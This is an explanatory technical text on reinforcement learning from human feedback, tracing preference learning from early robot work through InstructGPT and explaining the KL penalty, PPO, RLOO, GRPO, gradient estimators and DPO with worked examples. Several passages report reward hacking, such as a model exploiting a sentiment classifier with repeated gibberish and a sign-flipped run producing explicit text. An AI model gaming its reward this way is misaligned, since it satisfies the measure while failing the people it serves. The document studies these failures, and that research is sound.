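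Akrour, Schoenauer and colleagues (2014), in *Programming by Feedback*, added a user who makes mistakes. Their user is always right when one attempt is better by more than a certain margin and becomes less reliable as the difference shrinks. In the 2017 model, some answers are random even for the most obvious pairs. With the 2014 method, a real humanoid robot learned to reach a target position, such as a raised hand, after 10 to 24 interactions. Surprisingly, in simulated tests the user made more mistakes when the program underestimated the user's competence, because the program learned more slowly and kept showing poor attempts that were hard to tell apart.

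Christiano and colleagues write that their algorithm follows the same basic approach as the 2012 and 2014 work of Akrour's group, and that their way of asking questions closely follows Wilson's. They present scale as their main contribution. The policies in *APRIL* were networks with 37 and 397 parameters, and the learned score was a weighted sum of how much time the robot spent in each type of situation. The 2017 agents learned Atari games from the screen image, with a deep network as the reward model. People answered about a hundred times as many questions as in the earlier work but spent less than ten times as long answering them, because they judged short clips instead of whole attempts.

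They overstate one contrast when they describe the earlier systems as relying on hand-coded features. The program in *APRIL* found its types of situation by automatically grouping the robot's sensor readings. Its limitation was that the score was a simple weighted sum of those types.

A second difference is that the 2017 agents learned from human contractors given a few lines of instructions, while the tests of 2011 and 2012, and most of those of 2014, used simulated experts. Real people had trained agents before, but TAMER used only a learned model of their approval and COACH used only a policy gradient. The 2017 experiments combined the two and made them work on large tasks. It is therefore fair to call these experiments the origin of RLHF if the term means this particular method, which OpenAI later applied to language models, but the idea of learning a reward from people's comparisons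 is older.

The name "reinforcement learning from human feedback" came later. Christiano and colleagues used the phrase "reinforcement learning from actual human feedback" only for other people's experiments, including TAMER and COACH. In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues put the method under "learning from human preference". OpenAI's 2019 paper had "human preferences" in its title, and its 2020 summarization paper had "human feedback". In 2021, Lee and colleagues still called the method "preference-based RL". The abbreviation RLHF became common in 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic used the method to train chatbots.

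## Applying the method to language models

Between 2019 and 2022, OpenAI adapted the 2017 method to text in three projects. Ziegler and colleagues trained a language model to continue stories and write summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues focused on summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the third project, which produced InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT.

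| | 2019 study | 2020 study | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 774 million parameters | 6.7 billion | 175 billion |
| Task | Story continuations, summaries | Summaries | Any written request |
| Human judgments | Best of four texts, 5,000 to 60,000 times | 64,832 comparisons of two summaries | Rankings of four to nine answers, for 33,000 prompts |
| Start of reinforcement learning | Mostly a model without examples of the task | A model trained on human-written summaries | A model trained on human-written answers |

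### From joystick movements to tokens

When a game agent chooses a joystick movement, the game produces the next screen, whereas a language model's next input is the existing text plus the token it chose. This removes the game, which was one barrier to backpropagation in 2017. Each token is still drawn at random, so training still depends on the score-function estimator.

In 2017, the reward model gave each step of a clip its own reward and added these up. For text, people compare whole answers to the same prompt, and the reward model outputs one score for each answer, at the last token. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a new final layer that outputs this single score instead of one for each word in the vocabulary. It therefore no longer helps identify how much each part of the answer contributed to the score.

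Nikulkov (2026) found in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* that an ordinary reward model's output is a poor guide to quality before the end of an answer. Reward models built on seven different language models picked the better of two complete answers 84 to 94% of the time, but their outputs halfway through the same answers did so only 48 to 60% of the time. Adding training terms that pulled each token's score towards the final one raised the halfway figure to as much as 88.9%, so the information needed to pick the better answer was often present by the halfway point.

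### Happy stories and copied summaries

Ziegler and colleagues gave their model a passage from a book and had it write the next 24 tokens. The continuation was supposed to be happy in one task and vividly descriptive in another. Labelers chose the best of four continuations, and the reward model learned to predict their choice with a softmax over its four scores, which extends the Bradley-Terry model from two options to four.

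For these tasks, 5,000 human choices were enough, and 20,000 gave no further improvement. Labelers preferred the trained model's continuations to the untuned model's 86% of the time for descriptiveness and 88% for happiness. The researchers also trained a model on a ready-made measure similar to happiness, the score of a classifier that had learned to recognize positive Amazon reviews. Labelers preferred the model trained on human choices to this one 77% of the time.

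The method worked less well for summarization, where the model mostly learned to copy. It took whole sentences from the source 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles. After training on 60,000 human choices, it still produced summaries that labelers preferred to the human-written reference summaries for 96% of Reddit posts and 84% of news articles.

The researchers told labelers to penalize inaccuracy but didn't mention copying, which is an easy way to be accurate. They then checked 30 Reddit summaries and 30 news summaries from each model. After two million training episodes, the model trained on human feedback wrote 26 accurate Reddit summaries and 29 accurate news summaries, compared with 8 and 19 for a model trained only on reference summaries. Still, labelers slightly preferred a program that always copies the first three sentences, choosing it over the model trained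 on human feedback in 55% of comparisons on Reddit posts and 60% on news.

As in the 2017 experiments, summarization worked better when people kept judging the current model's output during training. Labelers preferred the resulting summaries by roughly two to one over those of a model trained on 60,000 judgments of only the original model's summaries. For story continuations, it made no difference when the judgments were collected.

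### The KL penalty

An Atari agent starts with random behavior, so it has no skills to lose. A language model starts with fluent English, and reinforcement learning can destroy it. Ziegler and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the reward model's score r:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

Here π is the model in training, ρ is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a council summary scores 2.0, β is 0.1 and the logarithm of the ratio is 5. The net reward is 2.0 − 0.1 · 5 = 1.5. A log-ratio of 5 means that the summary is about 148 times as probable under π as under ρ. Over thirteen words, a factor of only 1.47 per word is enough to produce that ratio.

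The average log-ratio over the texts that the current model writes is called the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which gives the penalty its name. This average is never negative, but the log-ratio of a single text is negative if the text is less probable under the current model than under the starting model. Such a text receives a small bonus instead of a penalty.

The penalty makes the reward depend on the model's parameters, but the score-function estimator was derived for a reward that does not. This dependence adds a term to the gradient equal to −β times the average of ∇log π. That average is zero, so the estimator is still correct.

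The penalty also changes what the model learns in the end. Without it, the best policy always writes the top-scoring text. With it, the best policy is proportional to

ρ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

so it shifts probability towards high-scoring texts but remembers the starting model. If the starting model writes "close" with probability 0.665 and only "close" earns a reward of 1, the ideal probability is 0.844 for β = 1 and 0.936 for β = 0.5. The effect is larger when scores are close. Suppose readers split 60 to 40 on whether a summary should give the council's reason, the two kinds of summary score 0.6 and 0.4, and the starting model gives the reason half the time. With β = 0.1, the trained model gives it 88% of the time instead of always.

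Ziegler and colleagues also trained a model to maximize the Amazon classifier's score without the penalty. It responded to several unrelated story openings with the same words, including "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". The classifier gave the model's texts an average score of about 8, which corresponds to an estimated 99.97% probability of being positive. When the researchers added a bonus for variety, the model produced different text that was still gibberish.

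In this study, the penalty kept the outputs varied and close to the kind of text that the reward model was trained on. In the story tasks, people rated only the style, so the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the continuations coherent and on topic. They adjusted β during training to keep the average log-ratio near a target of 6 for descriptive texts and 10 for happy ones.

### A sign error overnight

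One of the 2019 training runs went spectacularly wrong. A code change flipped the sign of the reward. By itself, this would usually have led to incoherent text, since the penalty for abandoning normal language would have turned into a bonus. But the same bug also flipped the sign of the KL penalty, so the two reversals cancelled there. In effect, the program maximized

−r(x, y) − β · log(π(y | x) / ρ(y | x))

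and the model learned to write natural language that people would rate as low as possible.

The instructions told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, but the model soon produced only such text, however innocent the opening passage was. The researchers were asleep while the model trained and noticed the problem only when training had finished. They suggest letting every labeler stop a run, much as the Andon cord in Toyota's factories lets workers stop the production line.

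The failure came from the sign of the reward, not from the human judgments. A reward model that can identify what people like can also identify what they hate, so reversing the sign of its output trains the policy to produce what they hate. The KL penalty made the outcome worse because it kept the offensive text fluent.

### Better summaries in 2020

Stiennon and colleagues changed the procedure in three ways. Before reinforcement learning, they trained the model on summaries that Reddit users had written of their own posts. They collected human comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, which made it easier to supervise the labelers closely. They also gave the network that predicts the baseline its own parameters, because updates to a shared network could damage the language model early in training.

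Labelers preferred summaries from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the Reddit users' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that was trained only to imitate the users' summaries, the figure was 43%. Even a perfect imitator would be preferred only about half the time, and human feedback let the much smaller model exceed that limit.

Some of the advantage came from length, because the models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which can cover more of the post. Correcting for length lowered the rate at which people preferred their summaries by about 5 percentage points, though the 6.7-billion-parameter model still won about 65% of its comparisons. Length explained roughly a third of that model's lead over a supervised model of the same size. The reward model also tended to favor longer summaries. When labelers improved a summary by shortening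 it, the reward model scored the improved version higher only 63% of the time, while people preferred it 76% of the time.

A larger uncertainty comes from the different amounts of human effort behind the two kinds of training. The comparisons took thousands of hours of labelers' time, and Stiennon and colleagues could not afford to have people write an equivalent number of high-quality summaries for a supervised model. Their result shows that feedback beats imitating Reddit users, who often write carelessly, but leaves open whether it beats imitating careful professionals.

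The study also compared the reward model with ROUGE, the word-matching score, by generating many summaries and keeping the one that scored highest. With ROUGE as the score, quality peaked at fewer candidates and at a much lower level than with the reward model. ROUGE matched labelers' preferences about 57% of the time on pairs of summaries from the supervised models, but only about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on pairs from a model trained on feedback. The reward model matched them 62% of the time on the latter pairs. Pushing the reward model's score too far also eventually made summaries worse.

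### InstructGPT

InstructGPT extended the method from one task to almost anything that people ask in writing. Most of the prompts came from customers who were trying out earlier versions of the model. Ouyang and colleagues trained it in three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote model answers, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, learned to imitate them on about 13,000 prompts.
2. Labelers ranked four to nine answers to each of 33,000 prompts, and a reward model with 6 billion parameters learned from the rankings.
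3. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty trained the model on 31,000 further prompts, with the reward model as the judge.

A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairwise comparisons, but these are closely related. Shuffling them all into one dataset made the reward model overfit after a single pass. The team solved this by processing all the comparisons for a prompt together.

Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT to the original GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a carefully written introduction showing how to follow instructions. They even preferred the InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion.

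These comparisons measure the combined effect of the demonstrations and the feedback. Comparing InstructGPT with the 175-billion-parameter model from step 1, which had learned only from the demonstrations, is a better test of reinforcement learning. Labelers preferred InstructGPT 73% of the time, so the third step contributed a great deal. Most of these judgments came from the group of labelers who had supplied the training data, but labelers who had supplied none preferred InstructGPT about as often.

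Labelers also preferred InstructGPT to versions of GPT-3 trained on two large public collections of language tasks, 78% of the time for FLAN and 79% for T0. Ouyang and colleagues point out that public collections are weighted toward tasks with answers that a program can check, such as classification. In about 57% of their prompts, customers asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, which have no correct answer.

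Some of the improvement went beyond style. When the answer was supposed to use only information in the prompt, InstructGPT's output contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. InstructGPT showed no significant improvement on tests of social bias, and it still sometimes answered as if a false premise in the prompt were true.

Reinforcement learning also made the model worse at some standard tests, such as answering questions about a text and translating French. To limit this, the team mixed in ordinary next-word training on the kind of text GPT-3 originally learned from. This largely reversed the decline, and labelers did not like the answers any less.

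### PPO's clipped update

All three projects trained their models with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*. PPO is designed to make more than one update from each batch of samples. The plain score-function estimate is correct only for the parameters that generated the samples, and reusing those samples for further updates often changes the policy so much that it collapses.

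For a language model, one round of PPO goes like this:

1. The current model writes answers to a batch of prompts, and the program records the probability of each token.
2. The reward model scores the answers, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A second network, called the value network or critic, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. The difference between the actual and the predicted reward gives an estimate of the token's advantage, A.
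4. The program updates the model several times on the same answers, using the clipped objective below.
5. It discards the answers and starts again with the updated model.

The objective uses the ratio q between a token's new probability and its recorded one. For each token, the program maximizes

min(q · A, clip(q, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip replaces any value outside the range with the nearest limit, and ε is typically 0.2. At the first update q is 1, and the gradient of q · A is exactly A · ∇log π, the familiar estimate. Clipping matters only in the later updates.

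Suppose the model wrote "close", which had a probability of 0.665 and an advantage of 0.335. The updates raise its probability until the ratio reaches 1.2, at a probability of 0.798. Beyond that, the clipped term is constant, so "close" gets no further increase from this batch. If the model instead wrote "sell", with a probability of 0.245 and an advantage of −0.665, the updates lower its probability until the ratio reaches 0.8, at a probability of 0.196.

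The formula takes the minimum to handle the case where a probability moves the wrong way. Suppose updates for other words raise the probability of "sell" to 0.343, a ratio of 1.4. The clipped term is then −0.798 and the unclipped term is −0.931. The program uses the unclipped term because it is lower. That term still has a gradient, so the next update can bring the probability back down.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping on seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with ε = 0.2 scored 0.82 on average. Without clipping, the average was −0.39, mainly because one robot did far worse than the random policy.

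PPO's clipping and the KL penalty both limit how much the model changes. Clipping limits change relative to the model from a few updates ago, so the model can still drift far from where it started over many updates. The KL penalty limits that drift by penalizing differences from the starting model throughout training.

### Several answers to one prompt

PPO needs a lot of memory for large models because it typically keeps four of them loaded at once: the model in training, the frozen starting model, the reward model and the value network. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) tested how much of PPO's machinery is needed to train language models. Clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and switching it off made no meaningful difference. Relying on the value network's predictions, which reduces noise but introduces errors, made the results worse.

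"Back to Basics" argues that PPO solves a problem that pretrained language models rarely have. A robot that starts from random behavior can ruin its policy with one bad update. A pretrained model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens, so the gradient is less noisy. In the paper's experiments, a basic policy gradient method, which credits each token with the reward that actually followed it and subtracts a learned baseline, achieved win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. Treating the whole answer as a single action was simpler and did no worse. These results may not extend to long mathematical reasoning, where Li and colleagues later saw surges in the gradient with conventional baselines.

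Ahmadian and colleagues got their best results with REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, or RLOO. The model writes k answers to the same prompt, and the baseline for each answer is the average reward of the others:

Aᵢ = Rᵢ − (sum of the other rewards) / (k − 1)

Leaving out the answer's own reward keeps the baseline independent of that answer, so the gradient estimate is still exactly right on average. The method doesn't need a value network, but the model has to generate more answers.

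Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is similar. According to *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in a project on mathematical reasoning. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping but replaces the value network with a calculation that *Adaptive Group Policy Optimization* (2025) gives as

Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − average of the group) / (standard deviation of the group)

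Suppose four summaries of the council article earn these rewards:

| Reward | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.33 | 1.41 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | −1.33 | −1.41 |

GRPO's average includes the answer's own reward, which breaks the independence rule, but this only scales the average gradient by (k − 1)/k. Dividing by the standard deviation has a bigger effect, because it gives a trivial difference between summaries as much weight as a large one. If the rewards were 1.01, 1, 1 and 0.99, the RLOO advantages would shrink to about a hundredth of their size, while the GRPO advantages would stay the same.

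DeepSeek used GRPO to train its general-purpose model as well as for mathematics. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing that model closer to human preferences and improving its test results. It also notes that the value network GRPO removes is typically as large as the language model.

In April 2026, Nikulkov, a researcher at Meta, still called PPO the most commonly used algorithm for RLHF with a learned reward model. He cut its peak memory use by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, with no loss of quality, by letting one network serve as both reward model and value network. GRPO, which does away with the value network, is prominent in training for mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer. The survey *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes GRPO as needing no reward model, but it still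 needs a source of rewards, which can be either a reward model or an answer key.

In the November 2026 edition of the textbook, Lambert describes RLHF as one of three stages that follow a language model's original training. Supervised training on example answers comes first, then training on human preferences, and then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The textbook also covers newer algorithms related to GRPO, such as GSPO and CISPO, which calculate or clip the probability ratio differently.

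### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

Methods that compare answers to the same prompt need rewards that differ between those answers. If every answer in a group gets the same reward, every advantage is zero. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025), a study of GRPO on mathematical proofs, notes that the model learns nothing from a problem when all attempts succeed or all fail. With eight attempts per problem and a 5% chance of success on each, all eight fail 66% of the time. The study's program therefore saves the answers with nonzero advantages and updates the model only when it has collected enough of them.

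Reward models rarely give exactly equal scores, but nearly equal scores cause a milder form of the same problem. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) measure how close the scores are by reward variance, the variance of the scores a reward model gives to one policy's answers to the same prompt. Researchers usually judge reward models by their accuracy, the share of pairs they rank correctly. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while the gradient also depends on the distances between them.

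Suppose the model writes "close", "sell" and "keep" with equal probability, and a reward model scores them 0.51, 0.49 and 0.50. If "close" is best and "sell" is worst, this ranking is perfect, but the gradient for "close" is only 0.0033, compared with 0.222 from the careful reader who gave scores of 1, 0 and 0. The biased reader who liked good news ranked "keep" above "close" but still gave "close" a gradient of 0.089, so the model would at first learn the right word 27 times as fast from that reader as from the reward model.

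Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the inverse cube root of the reward variance. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer. They also prove that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly, provided that the inaccurate model gives a high score to a good answer that the policy sometimes generates. The proofs assume exact gradients, without sampling noise.

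They then trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters using RLOO. They used a separate, high-quality reward model to stand in for true human preferences and trained the language model with six others, all adjusted to the same overall scale. One of the six ranked every pair of answers correctly but gave them similar scores, with a variance of 0.111. The other five had variances from 0.314 to 0.630 and ranked only 59 to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly. The true reward rose much more slowly with the perfectly accurate reward model than with the less accurate ones.

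Across the six teachers, the gain in true reward after one pass through the prompts correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers. The negative correlation may not hold in general, because the researchers deliberately built the most accurate teacher to have the lowest variance. Accuracy and variance combined predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

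For the first couple of passes, training on some of the imperfect reward models worked better than training directly on the true reward, which had a variance of only 0.256. The advantage faded with longer training, because the true reward levelled off sooner under an imperfect reward model and could start to fall. A large spread of scores makes learning fast, but whether that learning raises the true reward depends on how accurate the scores are.

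The best reward model also depends on the language model being trained. A reward model may give clearly different scores to one language model's answers but nearly the same score to all of another's. When Razin and colleagues paired several language models with four publicly available reward models, no single reward model was best for every language model. A developer therefore can't determine which reward model to use from an accuracy ranking alone.

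## Training on preferences without a sampled gradient

PPO, RLOO and GRPO use a reward model only for its scores. But a reward model is a neural network, so we can also compute how its score would change if the text changed slightly. OpenAI's 2020 summarization study set off an online debate about why training didn't use this information and whether reinforcement learning was needed.

One suggestion was to collect feedback word by word. A reader who knows that the council isn't selling the pool can strike out "sell", and a supervised loss can then lower that word's probability. This works when the mistake is a single word, but a summary that leaves out the main point has no wrong word to strike out. The other suggestion was to backpropagate from the reward model's score directly into the language model.

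### The one missing derivative

The path from the language model's parameters to the reward looks like this:

parameters → word probabilities → sampled word → embedding → reward model → reward

The computer can differentiate every step except the draw, where a tiny change in the probabilities almost never changes which word comes out.

Sampling a word blocks only part of the gradient. Asadulaev, Ognev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Value-Gradient Hypothesis of RL for LLMs* that a language model's words are also connected through attention, a mechanism that lets each position use the internal states computed at earlier positions. When GRPO reinforces the word "Repairs", the gradient flows back through attention into the states behind the first sentence, with the words of that sentence held fixed. The gradient omits only the effect of choosing a different earlier word.

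They prove that this missing part is at most proportional to the square root of the model's uncertainty about the word (its entropy), and suggest that this helps explain why GRPO works without a value network. Pretrained models predict most words with near certainty, so the gap is usually small, but it can be largest where several words are plausible. With a vocabulary of 50,000, the bound for a choice between "close", "sell" and "keep" at probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 is almost four times the bound for a word with a 99% favorite and one alternative. The model also has the most to learn from a reward on these uncertain words. GRPO still uses the reward only as a number that multiplies the gradient, whichever path the gradient takes.

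### Mixtures of words

The simplest way to restore the missing derivative is to skip sampling and pass on an average of the word embeddings, weighted by the words' probabilities. The differentiable alternative to MIXER did this with the k most probable words. *Alleviate Exposure Bias in Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Yuan, Feng and colleagues, 2021) explains that averaging over the whole vocabulary works badly because thousands of improbable words each contribute a little and together blur the result. Its method keeps every word whose probability is above a certain fraction of the top word's, so the number of words in the average varies with the context.

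They trained on reference texts, without a reward model, and reported better BLEU and ROUGE-2 scores. But the finished model generated better text with exact words than with mixtures, because small errors in the mixtures accumulated.

A weighted mixture also removes the randomness, so the model no longer explores. The Gumbel-softmax, which two groups of researchers introduced independently, puts it back. The program adds random noise to each word's score, drawn from a bell-like distribution called the Gumbel distribution, and applies a softmax to the results:

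yᵢ = e^((ℓᵢ + gᵢ)/τ) / Σ e^((ℓⱼ + gⱼ)/τ)

Here ℓ is a word's score, g is its noise and τ is a temperature that controls how sharp the mixture is. With this kind of noise, each word has the highest ℓ + g with exactly its ordinary probability. All the randomness is now in g, which doesn't depend on the parameters, so the gradient is pathwise, like the one for the brightness of a pixel.

Suppose the scores are 2, 1 and 0 and the noise values are −0.2, 1.3 and 0.4. The totals are 1.8, 2.3 and 0.4, so this draw selects "sell", which has the highest total.

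| Temperature τ | close | sell | keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.360 | 0.462 | 0.179 |
| 0.5 | 0.265 | 0.719 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 0.000 |

At a low temperature the mixture is almost a single word, but its derivatives become erratic. The derivative of a word's share y with respect to its own score is y(1 − y)/τ. At τ = 0.1 this is close to zero for most draws but jumps to as much as 2.5 when two words nearly tie. Yuan and colleagues report that researchers usually keep the temperature at 0.5 or above for this reason, so the model trains on mixtures that never occur in use.

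### A biased shortcut

The straight-through estimator avoids feeding mixtures to the reward model. In the forward pass, the program samples a real word, and the reward model scores the resulting text. In the backward pass, the program computes derivatives as if it had passed on the probabilities, or the Gumbel-softmax mixture, instead of the sampled word. The gradient therefore doesn't match the calculation that produced the score.

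The error in this gradient depends on how the reward model would score mixtures of words. Suppose it gives "close" a score of 1 and the other two words 0, and scores a mixture by the share of "close" in it. With probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, the straight-through gradient is (0.223, −0.163, −0.060) for every draw, which equals the true gradient.

But nobody trained the reward model on mixtures, so its scores for them could be anything. Suppose it scores them as

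share of "close" + 4 · share of "close" · share of "sell"

Real words get the same scores as before, so no test on real text could distinguish the two reward models. A half-and-half mixture of "close" and "sell" now scores 1.5, more than any real word, and the average straight-through gradient becomes (0.008, 0.169, −0.177). Training would mostly raise the probability of "sell", which makes the summary wrong. Drawing more samples wouldn't help, because the average itself is wrong. The score-function estimator gives the right average gradient with either reward model, since it uses only the scores of real words.

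The example is contrived, and real reward models may behave better between words. That isn't guaranteed, so experiments are needed to find out whether these shortcuts work.

### Language models trained by backpropagation

Nel (2026), in *GRADE*, compared these shortcuts directly with policy gradients. Nel trained a 4-billion-parameter model to continue the opening of a film review positively, in at most 64 tokens. The reward came from a classifier trained to recognize positive reviews. Every method ran for 250 steps of 16 texts each, with the same learning rate and KL penalty weight.

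| Method | Reward on test prompts | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.510 | 1.5 hours |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 1 hour |
| Gumbel-softmax mixtures | 0.590 | 2 hours |
| Gumbel-softmax with straight-through | 0.763 | 2 hours |

The straight-through version reached the highest reward by a wide margin. Training on the mixtures themselves was unstable, and the gradient's norm (its overall size) occasionally rose above 200. Nel had planned to lower the temperature from 2 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but training ran for only 250, so the temperature fell only to about 1.8. The mixtures were therefore blurry throughout, and the experiment doesn't show how sharper ones would have done.

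Nel attributes the success to less noisy gradients. The table shows that backpropagation can raise a reward model's score quickly, but not that the texts were better, because the same classifier supplied the gradient and scored the reviews, with no other evaluation. A method that follows the classifier's derivatives is well suited to finding wording that the classifier scores too highly.

The straight-through model also ended up much further from the starting model, with a KL divergence of about 10 to 12, while REINFORCE's stayed near zero. With a penalty weight of 0.1, a divergence of 11 gives a penalty of 1.1, which is more than the reward of 0.763. If the penalty used the same figures, REINFORCE did better on the objective that both methods were supposed to maximize. The reported gradient noise is also hard to interpret. The standard deviation was 0.003 for the straight-through method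 and 0.050 for REINFORCE, but scaling down all of a method's gradients lowers their standard deviation without making them more precise.

REINFORCE also trained for only half as long. Comparisons per training step can mislead. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) tested a different way of making rewards more informative, in which a program judged each step of a mathematical solution by sampling continuations from it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this method beat ordinary GRPO per update. But when both could generate the same number of tokens, it ended 14.3 percentage points behind, because the continuations used up 91% of its tokens. Nobody has yet run such a test for *GRADE*.

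*Differentiable Reward Optimization for LLM based TTS system* (Gao, Du and Zhang, 2025) applies the Gumbel-softmax to speech. A language model generates sound tokens, which another program turns into audio. The reward model takes the tokens as input, so the gradient doesn't have to pass through the audio.

A more cautious use of the reward model's gradient is to let it decide which words deserve the credit. Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, keep GRPO's sampling and its advantage A for the whole answer, and change only how the program divides A among the words:

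1. The reward model scores the answer, and backpropagation gives the derivative of the score with respect to each word's embedding.
2. A straight-through step converts this into a direction g for the word scores at each position, the direction that should raise the reward.
3. The program compares g with k, the direction that makes the sampled word more probable. The product d = g · k is positive if making that word more probable should raise the reward.
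4. Each word's weight is proportional to e^(A · d/τ), scaled so that the weights average 1.

Suppose the summary about selling the pool gets an advantage of −1, and d is −0.5 for "sell" and 0 for the other twelve words. With τ = 1, the weight is 1.57 for "sell" and 0.95 for each of the other words, whereas GRPO would have penalized all thirteen equally.

With this method, an error in the reward model's gradient can penalize the wrong word, but it can't turn a penalty into a reward, because the weights are always positive. In tests on two model families, each with two starting points, the method had higher average results than GRPO on all four measures. One measure was the score from the reward model used in training, and the other three were separate tests of chat quality. The method needs one extra backward pass through the reward model for each answer, and the reward model must split text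 into the same tokens as the language model.

Methods that never differentiate the reward can also use Gumbel noise. In *SofT-GRPO*, Zheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) let models reason in mixtures of words before giving an ordinary answer to a mathematics problem. They treat the noise as the model's action, calculate its probability, and reinforce noise that led to correct answers. This applies the score-function estimator to continuous noise instead of words. Compared with ordinary GRPO, accuracy on a single attempt rose by only 0.13 percentage points on average across three models, while the chance that at least one of 32 attempts succeeded rose by 2.19 points. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.25 made training collapse. Zheng and colleagues think this happened because the mixtures had moved too far from the real words the model was trained on.

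### Images and video

Image diffusion models don't have this problem, because every picture between the random noise and the finished image is a grid of continuous numbers. If a reward model gives a brighter sky a higher score, backpropagation can carry the gradient of that score to the pixels and back through every step to the parameters. ReFL, DRaFT and AlignProp, three methods from 2023, train image models this way. *Video Diffusion Alignment via Reward Gradients* (Prabhudesai, Mendonca and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to video, with reward models that include CLIP, which measures how well a picture fits a description.

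The gradient shows how changing each pixel would affect the reward, so these methods need fewer samples than a policy gradient does. However, according to *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, which studies a closely related type of image model, the intermediate results of all the steps don't fit in memory for a large modern model, and the gradient can grow as it passes backward through the steps. If each step multiplied it by 1.2, it would be about 9,100 times larger after 50 steps. One version of DRaFT limits both problems by backpropagating through only the last few steps.

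When the reward model is imperfect, following its detailed gradients can raise the score by improving the picture or by adding a texture that the model overrates. Training with a policy gradient can exploit the same flaw, but only after it happens to sample a picture with that texture.

Gradients can't be backpropagated through a reward that has no derivative, even if the model's outputs are continuous. *Reward Fine-Tuning Two-Step Diffusion Models via Learning Differentiable Latent-Space Surrogate Reward* trains a network to imitate the reward and backpropagates through that network instead.

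Some diffusion models produce discrete sequences, so gradients again can't pass directly through the sampling steps. *Fine-Tuning Discrete Diffusion Models via Reward Optimization* uses the Gumbel-softmax to backpropagate a reward through the whole process of generating DNA and protein sequences. *VGAS* (2026) steers such models while they generate. If the reward is differentiable, it uses a biased straight-through gradient and averages out part of the Gumbel noise. Otherwise it uses the score-function identity, which has higher variance.

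### The reward hidden in the policy

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. It trains the language model on people's comparisons with a supervised loss, so backpropagation never has to pass through a sampled word.

The derivation starts from the best policy under the KL penalty, π*, which reweights the starting model ρ by the reward:

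π*(y | x) = ρ(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the normalizer, the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Calculating it exactly would mean summing ρ · e^(r/β) over every possible text, which is infeasible. Estimating it from samples is also impractical because a few rare texts with high rewards dominate the sum. In *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025) calculate that with β = 0.1 and rewards that follow a standard normal distribution, a reasonable estimate would take about 10⁴⁰ samples.

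DPO turns the formula around. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β · log(π*(y | x) / ρ(y | x)) + β · log Z(x)

The reward of a text is therefore β times its log-ratio, the logarithm of how much more probable the best policy makes it than the starting model does, plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it disappears when one subtracts their rewards:

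r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) = β · log(π*(y₁ | x) / ρ(y₁ | x)) − β · log(π*(y₂ | x) / ρ(y₂ | x))

The Bradley-Terry model needs only this difference to predict which answer a person will prefer. The last step is to replace the unknown π* with the model in training, π, and adjust its parameters until it predicts people's choices well. For a pair in which the person preferred the answer y₊ to the answer y₋, the loss is

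−log σ(β · log(π(y₊ | x) / ρ(y₊ | x)) − β · log(π(y₋ | x) / ρ(y₋ | x)))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) is the logistic function. This is the 2017 loss for training a reward model, with β times the log-ratio in place of the reward.

One summary of the council article says that the council will close the pool, and another says that it will sell the pool. The reader prefers the first. If β is 0.1 and, partway through training, the log-ratio is 2 for the first summary and −1 for the second, the difference after multiplying by β is 0.1 · 2 − 0.1 · (−1) = 0.3. The model therefore gives the reader's choice a probability of σ(0.3) ≈ 0.574, and the loss is −log σ(0.3) ≈ 0.554. At the start of training, both log-ratios were 0, so the probability was 0.5 and the loss was about 0.693.

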